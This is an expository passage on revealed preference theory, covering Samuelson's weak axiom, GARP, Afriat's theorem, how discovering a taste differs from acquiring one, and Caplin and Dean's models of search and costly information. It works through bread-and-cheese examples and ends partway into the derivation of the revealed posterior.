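# Revealed preference and the claim that people learn their preferences from examples

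## What revealed preference theory says and assumes

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, an economist infers that she prefers apples. The theory consists of conditions that a record of choices must meet to be consistent with one coherent set of preferences, and methods for inferring those preferences from the record. Paul Samuelson began the theory in 1938, and economists have since applied it to household budgets, gambles and decisions about how to split money with a stranger.

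Economists who use the classical theory assume that the shopper already has preferences and acts on them. Another line of work, in economics and later in machine learning, starts from the claim that people discover what they want, often by looking at examples. Whether that claim conflicts with revealed preference theory depends on what the theory requires of a chooser, which is less than people often suppose.

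### Preferences, utility and choice sets

A preference relation is a person's ranking of alternatives. For any two alternatives x and y, she may rank x at least as high as y, y at least as high as x, or both, in which case she is indifferent. Economists usually require the relation to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z.

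A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that higher-ranked alternatives get higher numbers. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2021) cites Gérard Debreu's theorem that a continuous utility function can represent any preference relation that is complete, transitive and continuous. A preference relation is continuous, roughly, if the ranking does not jump between nearly identical alternatives. The numbers represent only the order of the alternatives, so doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged, and a basket with utility 10 is not "twice as good" as a basket with utility 5.

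The choice set is all the options available to a person when she chooses. For a shopper, it is everything she can afford given the prices and her budget. The choice set matters as much as the choice itself, because if she buys apples from a stall that sells only apples and pears, her purchase doesn't show whether she prefers apples to cherries.

Ordinary consumer theory derives a person's choices from her preferences, assuming that she picks something she ranks at least as high as everything else in the choice set. Revealed preference theory instead derives her ranking from what she chooses.

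### Samuelson's proposal

Economists once described utility as a quantity of satisfaction in the mind and used it to explain purchases, but the explanation was circular. In *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, his Nobel lecture, Samuelson (1970) recalled colleagues who insisted that people maximize utility. When asked what utility was, they could answer only that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that only the statement "people do what they do" remains when utility is removed from this argument.

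By the 1930s the leading theorists had given up measuring utility and worked with indifference curves, each of which joins the baskets that a consumer ranks equally. Samuelson argued in the journal *Economica* in 1938 that their criticism of utility also applied to these curves. If we can't learn how utility behaves by introspection, many people will doubt that we can learn the slope of an indifference curve that way. He wrote that much of even the newest analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

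Samuelson wanted hypotheses about observable prices and quantities that evidence could refute. By his own account, he got the idea while arguing with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler, who objected to an assumption about the curvature of indifference curves. Samuelson retorted that without that assumption, the index numbers in Haberler's doctoral thesis were no good. Those index numbers compare the cost of two baskets at two sets of prices. Thinking it over, Samuelson saw that such a comparison, perhaps with only two purchases, could refute the hypothesis that a consumer is maximizing anything.

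The resulting condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys basket x when she could have afforded a different basket y, she never buys y when she could have afforded x.

A shopper buys bread and cheese. In one week a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, and she buys four loaves and two cheeses, written (4,2). In another week the prices are reversed, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses, (2,4). At the first week's prices, her basket costs 2×4 + 1×2 = 10, and (2,4) would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. At the second week's prices, her basket costs 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, and (4,2) would have cost 1×4 + 2×2 = 8. So in each week she turned down the basket she bought in the other, although it would have left her 2 to spend on something extra. If more is better for her, she must rank (4,2) strictly above (2,4) and also (2,4) strictly above (4,2). No ranking allows both, and the two purchases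 violate the weak axiom.

The shopper also buys more of whichever good is expensive that week, which is unusual, but a consistent consumer may do the same. Samuelson mentions Irish peasants who depended so heavily on potatoes that a rise in the price made them poorer and could drive them to buy more. But no stable ranking can explain why the shopper passed over the cheaper basket twice.

### From pairs to chains

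Samuelson's axiom compares purchases two at a time, which is enough when there are two goods. With three goods, a person's purchases can satisfy the axiom and still reveal a preference for one basket over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Suppose a shopper faces three price lists and buys basket A = (2,1,0), then B = (0,2,1), then C = (1,0,2).

| Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
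|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,3) | 7 | 5 | 9 | A |
| (3,3,1) | 9 | 7 | 5 | B |
| (1,3,3) | 5 | 9 | 7 | C |

She buys A when she could have bought B, B when she could have bought C, and C when she could have bought A. But no two of these purchases contradict each other, because she could not afford A when she bought B, and the same holds for the other pairs. Samuelson guessed that ruling out such cycles of any length would close the gap. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the conjecture out of the published article. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and the condition became known as the strong axiom.

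Modern work mostly uses a slightly more lenient version, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person directly reveals a preference for basket x over basket y when she buys x although y costs no more. A chain of such comparisons reveals a preference for the first basket over the last. GARP requires that whenever she reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain of any length, x does not cost less than y at the prices at which she buys y. This version is more lenient because it allows someone who is indifferent between two baskets that cost the same to buy one today and the other tomorrow.

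### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes an increasing utility function must obey GARP. Sydney Afriat showed the much less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases obeys GARP, some increasing utility function can explain it. In a 1964 letter to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which Dembo and colleagues print at the head of their paper, he announced a completely general treatment of the problem and said that calculus was of no use for it. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964) sets out to build the function from a finite list of purchases. The version that economists cite appeared in 1967.

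Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A consumer who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function could have generated a set of purchases if and only if the set satisfies GARP, meaning that it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict comparison.

The link between the axiom and the function is a set of inequalities. Number the purchases, and write pᵢ for the prices at purchase i and xᵢ for the basket. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uᵢ, and positive numbers λᵢ, such that for every pair i and j

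uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of basket i, and λᵢ is the utility to the shopper of an extra unit of money on occasion i. The expression pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i at that day's prices. If basket j would have cost more, it may be better than basket i, but by no more than the utility of the extra money. If it would have cost less, it must be worse by at least the utility of the money saved.

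For the shopper with bread and cheese, the other basket was cheaper by 2 each time, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy.

If she switches her purchases, she buys (2,4) when bread is expensive and (4,2) when cheese is expensive. Each week, the basket she buys costs 8, and the other would have cost 10. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, and the values u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy them. These values give a utility function U, which for b loaves and c cheeses is the smaller of 2b + c − 8 and b + 2c − 8. In the first week she can afford only baskets with 2b + c of at most 8, so none has a utility above 0. The basket (2,4) has a utility of exactly 0, so she can't do better. The same reasoning applies to (4,2) in the second week.

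Many other functions fit the same purchases. The product b×c, for example, also has its highest affordable value at (2,4) in the first week and at (4,2) in the second, but it ranks other baskets differently. A short record therefore narrows down the shopper's preferences but does not fully determine them. Data of this kind also cannot rule out a concave utility function (roughly, one where she likes mixtures at least as well as extremes), because any finite set of purchases that passes GARP fits some concave function.

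The theorem needs the word "increasing" because a person who is indifferent between everything may choose anything. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) points out that complete indifference therefore fits any behaviour. The analyst has to assume something about what people are like, here that they would rather have more, before a record of choices can contradict the theory.

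### What the test holds fixed

A violation of GARP contradicts the hypothesis that a stable, well-informed and error-free person made these purchases, but it does not show which part of the hypothesis is wrong.

The bread-and-cheese shopper may have broken the axiom because her utility function changed between the two weeks, for example because a child who eats only cheese came home. Each week she would still have bought the best available basket by her ranking at the time. Or she may not have known all her options. If the cheese was on a shelf she never reached, she did not turn down the basket with more cheese, and the economist recorded a larger choice set than she had. The recorded prices can also be wrong. Economists who study choice under costly information drop the assumption that people know their options. A shopper who hasn't yet found out whether she likes a cheese could also break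 the axiom, as could one who put the wrong things in her bag by mistake.

According to Chambers and colleagues, the classical theory assumes that the subject has a preference and that every choice complies with it perfectly. They contrast this with a statistical approach, in which she may pick the worse of two options but picks the better one more than half the time. Both approaches assume that an underlying preference exists, but they differ on how closely behaviour follows it.

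More data about a person's choices cannot always separate her mistakes from her preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from what she does. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs, or may want the lift but always fail to look for it.

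Since almost nobody is perfectly consistent, Afriat also proposed a way to measure how large a person's inconsistencies are. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means no contradictions. For the bread-and-cheese shopper it is 0.8. If each budget is cut from 10 to 8, the basket she turned down is only just affordable, so a utility function that ranks the two baskets equally, such as the one built above, accounts for both purchases. With any smaller cut, the contradiction remains. On this measure she wastes as much as 20 percent of her money.

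Real people tend to do better than that. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian calculated violation indices for 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to optimal. Dembo and colleagues ran a harder test in the laboratory, where subjects divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid off in one of three equally likely states. Only a small fraction of subjects never violated GARP, but 76.8 percent scored above 0.9.

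These are respectable scores, but a high score can be easy to get. If a household spends all its money, and its income grows so fast that each year it can afford everything it could the year before and more, it cannot violate GARP whatever it buys, because it could not have afforded the later baskets in earlier years. Violations are possible only when budgets cross, which is part of why Dembo and colleagues checked how demanding their design was. The index also measures the size of a departure from consistency but not its cause, so a shopper might score 0.8 because she was careless, was misinformed or had changed her mind.

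### Where the preferences came from

Neither axiom concerns how the person came by her preferences. The test uses only a list of prices and baskets, with no information about what she knew, whom she had asked or what she had tried before. Its result is also the same whatever order the purchases were made in, so it cannot, by itself, detect learning.

So a woman who has loved cheese since childhood, another who copies her sister's shopping list and a third who tossed a coin years ago and has stuck to the result can all leave the same record and pass GARP. Passing also doesn't show that a shopper's preferences stayed the same over the period observed. The consistent shopper, who buys (2,4) and then (4,2), may maximize b×c throughout. But she may instead have wanted exactly two cheeses with every loaf in the first week and exactly two loaves with every cheese in the second. With 8 to spend at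 each week's prices, those tastes produce the same two purchases, so her choices satisfy GARP even if her tastes reversed.

Revealed preference theory is therefore not evidence that people know their tastes from the start, or that they learn them. The analyst assumes that shoppers know their tastes by treating the fitted function as something they already knew at each purchase.

### Summary of choice or cause of choice

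How strong that assumption is depends on what "preference" means. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts revealed preference theory with the older theory of utility maximization, in which preference is the primitive concept. There, preference has some content, such as pleasure or satisfaction, and choice follows from it. Revealed preference theory instead takes choice as primitive and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of choice behaviour. Saying that the shopper prefers bread to cheese then describes a pattern in her purchases, not a cause of them.

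Psychologists, and most people in ordinary speech, use "preference" to mean something mental rather than a pattern of choices. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as a mental process, conscious or unconscious, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. A person can have a preference in this sense without making any choice, and habit or fear can stop her from acting on it. She can also be wrong about what she prefers, whereas on the behavioural reading she can be wrong about little except what she will do next.

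Samuelson's own position was less clear-cut than the opening of his 1938 paper, which seems to strongly endorse the behavioural reading. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) traces Samuelson's work on utility at Harvard from contrasting lines of research in 1936 and 1937 to the settled view he held from about mid-1938, and rejects the label "behaviorist" for him.

Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected to equating choice with preference, since what a person chooses can differ from what she prefers. A guest who takes the smaller of two slices of cake may want the larger one but be acting out of politeness. An economist who infers her preference from her choice will then get it backwards, and if she is always polite, observing more such choices need not correct him. He can reply that, all things considered, she preferred the small slice with good manners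 to the large slice without, but that makes his claim true by definition. In *Rational fools* Sen called this approach "definitional egoism", in which a person counts as pursuing her own utility whatever she does, unless she is inconsistent.

Twenty years after the first essay, Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest's rule is never to take the largest slice. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If the large slice is removed, she takes the small one, although the medium slice is still available. Her choices look contradictory to anyone who does not know the rule. Afriat's theorem gives Sen's argument modest support, since it too needs an assumption from outside the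 record of choices, that more is better, before any choices can count as inconsistent.

An economist who wants only to predict can answer much of this, because he need not believe that the utility function is in anyone's head. Samuelson compared the consumer and the firm to a falling apple. A physicist can describe the apple's path as the solution to a minimization problem without supposing that the apple deliberates. The predictions such a description yields are what justify it. For example, if a profit-maximizing firm always buys more caviar when the price of fertilizer alone rises, then it will buy more fertilizer when the price of caviar alone rises. Samuelson could predict this without having seen the experiment.

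That seems right for much applied work on demand, but prediction sometimes requires knowing why people choose as they do. An economist who has seen the polite guest choose only from three slices, and has fitted a ranking with the medium slice on top, will be wrong when the plate holds two unless he also knows about her manners. Few economists stop at prediction, either. Near the end of the same lecture, Samuelson defended Pareto-optimality, the condition in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and tied its importance to "giving people what they want". For that purpose, the fitted function has to represent something that matters to the person herself, and the comparison with the apple no longer helps.

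## What it can mean to learn a preference

A shopper tries a cheese for the first time and buys more of it the next week. Most people would say she has learned something about her preferences, but that could mean any of four things. These meanings differ in who does the learning and whether the preference existed beforehand, so evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Four claims

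Learning a preference can mean that an observer finds out what a shopper likes, though she may have known it all along. She picks the option x with the highest utility u(x) in her choice set, and only the observer is unsure what u is. Revealed preference theory is a method for making this kind of inference. Software that "learns its users' preferences" usually does the same thing. As Franklin and colleagues describe, it typically infers preferences from what people have listened to or how they rated it.

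It is easy to mistake what an observer learns about a person's preferences for something the person has learned. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, give the example of voters. People who voted Republican in 2016 will probably vote differently in 2020 from people who voted Democrat, but they need not have learned anything by voting. Their 2016 votes only give the observer more information about leanings they already knew they had. According to *Time will tell* (2018), an observer of noisy choices can learn nothing about preferences without assuming something about the distribution of the noise or having further data, such as how long people take to decide.

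The shopper may instead be unsure of a fact. Her utility is u(x, s), where s is the state, and she knows how much she would like every option x in every state. She gives each state a probability p(s) and picks the option with the highest expected utility, Σ p(s)u(x, s). Learning the state changes p but not u.

Or she may know every fact about the cheese and still not know whether she likes it. Her utility is u(x, θ), where θ is her taste, fixed but unknown to her. She gives each possible taste a probability q(θ) and picks the x with the highest Σ q(θ)u(x, θ). Learning a preference here means discovering her taste. The economist Charles Plott proposed such a process in 1996. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) summarizes it as one in which people learn their own needs through reflection and practice.

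Finally, her utility function may itself change. Her utility is then u(x, k), where k stands for the lasting effects of her past meals, such as a habit or a trained palate. She may know k perfectly at every moment, so the formula needs no probabilities. Constructed preferences also belong here, because until she chooses, she has no utility function for the choice to match or fail to match.

### The label, the first bite and the twentieth meal

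Suppose the label on the cheese lists goat's milk and walnuts. If the shopper knows that she likes goat's cheese and that walnuts make her ill, she knows whether she wants the cheese once she reads the label. She has learned the state, and her tastes haven't changed. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) gives a starker example: berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. An observer learns nothing about the shopper's preferences until she buys the cheese or puts it back.

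The first bite is harder to classify. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguishes search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a consumer can determine by inspection before she buys, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which she can't. But "the taste of the tuna" covers two unknowns, how salty it is (a state) and how much she likes that much salt (her taste, in this report's sense). Nelson's analysis includes both. He assumes that all consumers have the same utility function when he defines the price of a unit of utility, so brands differ only in how good they are, but elsewhere he notes that a brand with high utility for some consumers has low utility for others.

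For one shopper and one cheese, learning her taste is mathematically the same as learning the cheese's quality. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who doesn't know a fixed list of numbers, one for each good, and estimates them from the enjoyment she gets. The equations are the same whether the numbers stand for her tastes or for the objective qualities of the goods. The difference matters once she acts on what she learned. If she learned that this batch was too salty, she should try another batch, but if she learned that she dislikes salty cheese, she should avoid salty cheeses from every maker.

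One bite may not settle either question. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) note in *Learning Models* that the same cereal tastes better on some days than on others, so a consumer has to average over several servings. This makes the twentieth meal harder to interpret. Suppose the shopper disliked the cheese at first and now likes it. She may have liked this sort of cheese all along and misjudged it from the first piece, in which case she has discovered a taste. Or she may have been right the first time, and the nineteen meals since have changed her taste.

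### Acquired taste

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker set out to explain the same fact without assuming that tastes change.

In their account, nobody wants concerts as such. People want music appreciation, M, along with other things, Z, and their utility U(M, Z) never changes. A listener produces appreciation from the time t she spends on music and her skill S as a listener:

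M = M(t, S).

Skill in period j depends on how much appreciation she produced before and on her education E:

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

The more skill she has, the more appreciation she gets from an hour of listening. Listening increases her skill, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time, and she consumes more of it, as she would of any good whose price had fallen. The same could be true of the cheese, if twenty meals teach her to notice flavours she missed at the first.

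Her utility function is fixed if it is defined over appreciation. But an economist who sees only how many hours she listens has to work with the function U(M(t, S), Z), which ranks hours of music against other things, and that ranking shifts as S grows. At this level, Stigler and Becker describe a change in taste, with k in the formula above standing for skill. A writer in Mises Daily complains that they define changes in taste out of existence by renaming them changes in "consumption capital". That is a fair description, but the renaming has consequences. For example, it implies that the time people spend on music is more likely to grow with exposure if their demand for appreciation rises sharply when it takes less time to produce. Stigler and Becker concede that their general thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

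Building a skill differs from finding something out. A person who is bored at her first concert isn't wrong about being bored, and no description of the music would have shown her an enjoyment she did not yet have. But she may well be wrong about whether twenty concerts would end her boredom. How quickly she would acquire the taste may be a fixed fact about her that she can only discover by going. So she can discover one thing about herself while another changes, and a record of growing attendance will not distinguish the discovery from the change. *Demand*, a survey chapter on cultural consumption, cites both consumption capital and learning by consuming as explanations for cultivated taste.

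### One violation, three explanations

The bread-and-cheese shopper, who bought (4,2) when bread was expensive and (2,4) when cheese was, broke the weak axiom. Suppose that she had never eaten this cheese before the first week and ate what she bought. Let her utility from b loaves and c cheeses be

(1 − a) ln b + a ln c,

where a is the weight she puts on cheese. Someone with this utility function spends the fraction a of her money on cheese. In the first week the shopper spent 2 of her 10 on cheese, so she acted as if a were 0.2. In the second she spent 8 of her 10, as if a were 0.8. Each of the following stories produces exactly those purchases.

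| Explanation | Before she eats the cheese | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the state | She puts a weight of 0.8 on mild cheese and 0 on sharp cheese, and thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that this one is mild | She knows that it is mild |
| She discovers a taste | She knows that it is a sharp blue cheese, and thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that her weight on such cheese is 0.8 and not 0 | She knows that her weight is 0.8 |
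| Her taste changes | She knows the cheese and her own weight on it, which is 0.2 | Eating the cheese has raised her weight to 0.8 |

In the first two rows, her expected weight before eating is ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0 = 0.2. Observer inference doesn't help here, because no fixed ranking that she already knew fits both weeks.

A disappointed shopper learns just as much, but her choices break no axiom. If she eats the cheese and finds that her weight on it is 0, she buys ten loaves and no cheese in the second week. She could not have afforded that basket in the first week, when it would have cost 20 and she had 10.

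### What further data would tell them apart

An experimenter could tell the shopper about the cheese without letting her taste it. If she was unsure only whether the cheese was mild, a trustworthy note that it is mild should move her from 0.2 to 0.8, and tasting it later should add nothing. If she was unsure of her own taste, facts about the cheese help only to the extent that it resembles foods she knows. If she has to acquire the taste, the note should have no effect. But a weak response to the note is hard to interpret, because she may not believe it. Nelson argues that calling a stomach remedy the "most soothing" carries no information, because its makers would say so even if it were the least soothing.

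Other shoppers' reactions help to show whether a shopper is learning about the state, here what the cheese is like, or about her own taste. If the cheese turns out to be mild, everyone who likes mild cheese should be pleased with it, whereas if each shopper is discovering her own taste, the same cheese should please some and disappoint others.

Repeated choices by many shoppers help separate discovery from change, because people with accurate expectations can't be pleasantly surprised on average. In the example, three shoppers should give up cheese for each one who takes to it, which leaves the average weight at 0.2. If nearly all of them buy more cheese after a week of eating it, either they were too pessimistic at first or they came to like it. In Frick and colleagues' formal version, someone learning a fixed but unknown utility acts on her current expectation of it, and her best forecast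 of tomorrow's expectation is today's. They show that repeated rounds of choices can distinguish such a person from someone whose tastes fluctuate, but a single round cannot. Their main model excludes any effect of past choices on present utility, so people receive information whatever they buy. It has to be extended to cover a shopper who learns about the cheese only by buying it.

Running the consistency test on more weeks of shopping combined isn't enough to show that preferences have changed. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* looks for preference changes across seasons, days and hours in scanner records of meat and vegetable purchases. According to the paper, a combined data set may score worse than its parts simply because more observations give more chances to fail the test.

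The experimenter can also change when the exposure happens. Letting some shoppers taste the cheese before the first week would show whether the tasting, rather than a child coming home, caused the switch. The spacing of the meals is more useful for showing how the tasting caused it. Ching and colleagues explain that in the standard model of a consumer who learns about a brand by using it, only the number of uses matters, not their timing. A habit, by contrast, should fade when the consumer stops using the brand. In 1996, Erdem and Keane fitted such a learning model to purchases, and it did better than a common formula that gives recent purchases more weight. This is decent but not conclusive evidence for learning, because a learner who forgets will also respond more to recent meals.

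Purchase records can also make it hard to tell learning from other behavior. Erdem, Keane and Sun found that a learning model and a model of households stocking up on discounts fitted much the same data about equally well. An analyst who assumes that all shoppers started with the same preferences will also misread the loyalty of any who have always loved cheese. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* warns that such errors can make learning look either larger or smaller than it is. Ching and colleagues therefore recommend adding other evidence, such as people's ratings over time. In one study of computer buyers, researchers had ratings of each brand in every period before purchase, so they could see how much the ratings changed after buyers consulted a particular source.

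Another clue is how much a shopper values keeping her options open. If she is sure of her taste, she gains nothing by postponing her choice, unless some fact is still unsettled. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) uses people's rankings of the menus they will later choose from to define when they become certain of their future taste, and therefore who learns it fastest. This evidence covers only the uncertainty that people know they have, because someone whose taste is about to change unexpectedly would also see no reason to keep her options open.

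### Reading, looking and eating

The shopper can read a description of the cheese, look at an example of it, or eat it. How much the shopper learns from each depends on the good. Anyone can see the style of a dress on the rail, but a shopper learns little about the tuna from an advertisement or a look at the tin. Nelson's example of an apartment's "charm" lies in between, since a visit can convey it but an advertisement can't.

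Smith and Swinyard (1983), in *Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, compared attitudes people formed by trying a product with those they formed from advertising. Attitudes based on trial predicted purchases very well, while those based on advertising predicted them significantly less well.

When the shopper eats a cheese, she gets a noisy sample of what she is trying to estimate, her own enjoyment. When she only looks at it, she has to predict her enjoyment from its colour and texture. If she doesn't know her taste for blue cheese, she has little to base the prediction on. She could look at fifty cheeses, rank them all with confidence, and never find out that she was wrong about most of them. She would learn about her options, such as that some cheeses have ash on the rind, but not about her preferences. Any skill she gained would also mostly be in judging how cheeses look.

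Evidence that people discover their tastes by consuming things does not by itself show that they discover them by looking at examples. One of Frick and colleagues' axioms even rules out a "mere exposure effect", in which an option that a person saw but did not choose affects her later behaviour. In their model, she can learn her taste over time, but not from seeing a brand she did not buy.

Looking at some goods is nearly the same as consuming them. Someone who reads two poems to compare them has consumed both, and someone choosing between two photographs for her wall gets a fair idea of what living with each will be like. But a person who compares two sets of driving directions on paper hasn't driven either route. She may prefer short directions with few turns when she reads them, then find at the first unmarked junction that she wanted something else.

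## Caplin and Dean on search and costly information

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean have extended revealed preference theory to people who don't fully know their options. In their models, looking at another option or thinking harder about a choice takes effort, so a person may sensibly stop before she has found the best option. They worked out what conditions her choices must meet and tested whether students in New York met them. Others have cited this work when arguing that people should give feedback on examples because they learn their preferences that way. Whether it supports that argument depends on what the people in these models and experiments are learning.

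### Choices made during a search

Suppose a shopper buys brie at a shop that also sells cheddar. Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that she may prefer the brie, or she may not have known about a better option.

A record of final choices can't show which of these is true. Whatever cheese she buys, her purchase is consistent with her having looked at no other. Caplin and Dean (2008) had already concluded that standard choice data are no use for studying how people search, because a simple model can account for any such data. They needed a richer record, which they call choice process data. It shows which option a person would pick at each moment of her search.

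Write C(t) for what she would pick after searching for a time t. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, set out two models of how C(t) changes. In the first, she has a fixed utility function u and a set S(t) of options that she has examined by time t. This set can grow but never shrinks, because she remembers what she has seen. At every moment she picks the best option in it:

C(t) = the x in S(t) with the highest u(x).

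The economist sees neither u nor S(t), but he can infer a preference from a switch. If she drops the brie for the cheddar, she has examined both, so she must like the cheddar more. These inferences must not contradict each other. She can't go from brie to cheddar and back to brie, nor can she switch from cheddar to brie in one shop and from brie to cheddar in a shop with a larger selection. Longer cycles are also impossible, such as switching from brie to cheddar in one shop, cheddar to gouda in a second and gouda to brie in a third. Caplin and Dean also prove that if a record contains no such contradictions, some fixed utility function and some sequence of examined sets could have produced it. The condition closely resembles the strong axiom, with switches in place of purchases.

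The second model adds a rule for when the shopper stops searching. Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. In Caplin and Dean's version, the shopper has a reservation level of utility and stops as soon as she finds an option that reaches it. If no option does, she examines them all.

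With this rule, some final choices are informative again. If the economist once saw her pick the brie and then keep looking, the brie must be below her reservation level. So if she later leaves another shop with a brie, she must have examined everything there and found nothing she liked more. Caplin and Dean also show that if the order of search varies between occasions, the model can account, with a fixed utility function, for some well-known anomalies, such as a tendency to stick with the option one already has.

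### An experiment with sums of money

Caplin, Dean and Martin tested both models in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). They used amounts of money as the options so that they would know exactly how much each was worth to their subjects. To make the amounts hard to compare, they wrote each one in words as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "seven plus three minus two". Undergraduates at New York University chose from 10, 20 or 40 of these sums, each with three or seven operations. Most sums were small, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35.

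In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit, and the researchers paid them for their final choice in two rounds drawn at random. The students failed to choose the largest sum almost 38 percent of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17 percent of what they could have had. When they chose among 40 sums of seven operations each, they failed 65 percent of the time and lost an average of $7.12. Taken at face value, these choices would suggest that the students often preferred less money to more.

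To collect choice process data, the researchers changed how they paid students. The 76 students in this version could select any sum at any time during a two-minute round and change their selection as often as they liked. A computer then drew a moment from the round at random, and the payment depended on what the student had selected at that moment. Since students didn't know the moment in advance, their best policy was to always keep selected the sum they currently thought was the largest. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 said outright that they had done this.

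Most switches were to larger sums. For almost 70 percent of the students, more than nine in ten switches fitted the first model. Caplin and colleagues classed 68 of the 76 students as sequential searchers, because their switches fitted that model better than those of at least 95 percent of simulated students who switched at random. Students missed the largest sum more often when they had more sums to choose from, but they were no more likely to switch to a smaller one. This suggests that they mostly went wrong by failing to examine a sum, and only occasionally by misjudging one they had examined. The researchers also fitted a rival model in which students examine every sum but make arithmetic errors. It required seemingly large errors, and even then it predicted that students would do much better with many complicated sums than they did.

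The table gives the results by number and difficulty of sums, with the reservation level that the researchers estimated for the sequential searchers.

| Sums to choose from | Operations in each | Missed the largest sum | Estimated reservation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

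A student who follows the reservation rule stops when her selected sum is above the reservation level and continues when it is below. The rule matched about 86 percent of these decisions for the simple sums and 78 percent for the complicated ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from arbitrary stopping. A fixed search time fit the data badly, because students who found a large sum early also stopped early.

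The students seem to have satisficed without searching optimally. Caplin and colleagues worked out the best policy for someone who finds each further look equally burdensome. That person's reservation level should not depend on how many sums there are, but the students' levels rose with the number. When payment depends on a random moment, the level should also fall during the round, because a late discovery is less likely to count, but the researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that students may have used a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings, which was Simon's original idea.

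### Information that a person pays for

In the search models, a person who examines an option learns everything about it. In practice, people often learn only part. A shopper may notice that a cheese is on sale without working out the discount. If she passes it over, an economist can't tell whether she dislikes the cheese or misjudged the price. Caplin (2016) makes the general point in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive.

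In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) allow for partial learning of any kind. They ask which patterns of mistakes could come from a person who weighs the cost of information against its benefit.

Consider a box that holds either mostly red or mostly blue balls. A player wins $1 if she names the right colour, and she may look into the box first. The model has these parts:

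- The state ω is the colour of most of the balls. The prior μ(ω) is the probability she gives each state before she looks, here one half.
- An action is something she can do, such as naming red. It yields a prize that depends on the state, and u is her utility from each prize. To keep the numbers simple, let her utility equal the dollars she wins.
- An information structure π describes which signals she receives, and how often, in each state. A quick glance might look red to her in 70 percent of red boxes and 30 percent of blue ones. After each signal she updates her prior by Bayes' rule, so when a box looks red she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it is red.
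- The attention cost K(π) is how much utility she gives up to get that information. It can be any number, or infinite for information that she has no way of getting.

G(A, π) is the utility she expects from a choice set A with information structure π if she takes the best action after every signal, before subtracting the information cost K(π). For the quick glance and the $1 prize, G is 0.7. She picks the information structure with the highest G(A, π) − K(π), which may well be a low-cost one that leaves her wrong 30 percent of the time.

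The economist doesn't observe what the decision maker sees when she looks, or how much effort looking takes her. He has state-dependent stochastic choice data, meaning the frequency P(a|ω) with which she takes each action a in each state ω. To collect these data, he has to know the state every time she chooses, as he would if he had filled the boxes himself.

### No improving action switches

From these frequencies the economist can calculate how likely each state was when she took a given action. Caplin and Dean call this the revealed posterior:

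γₐ(ω) = μ(ω)P(a|ω) / Σᵥ μ(v)P(a|v),

where the sum runs over all the states v.

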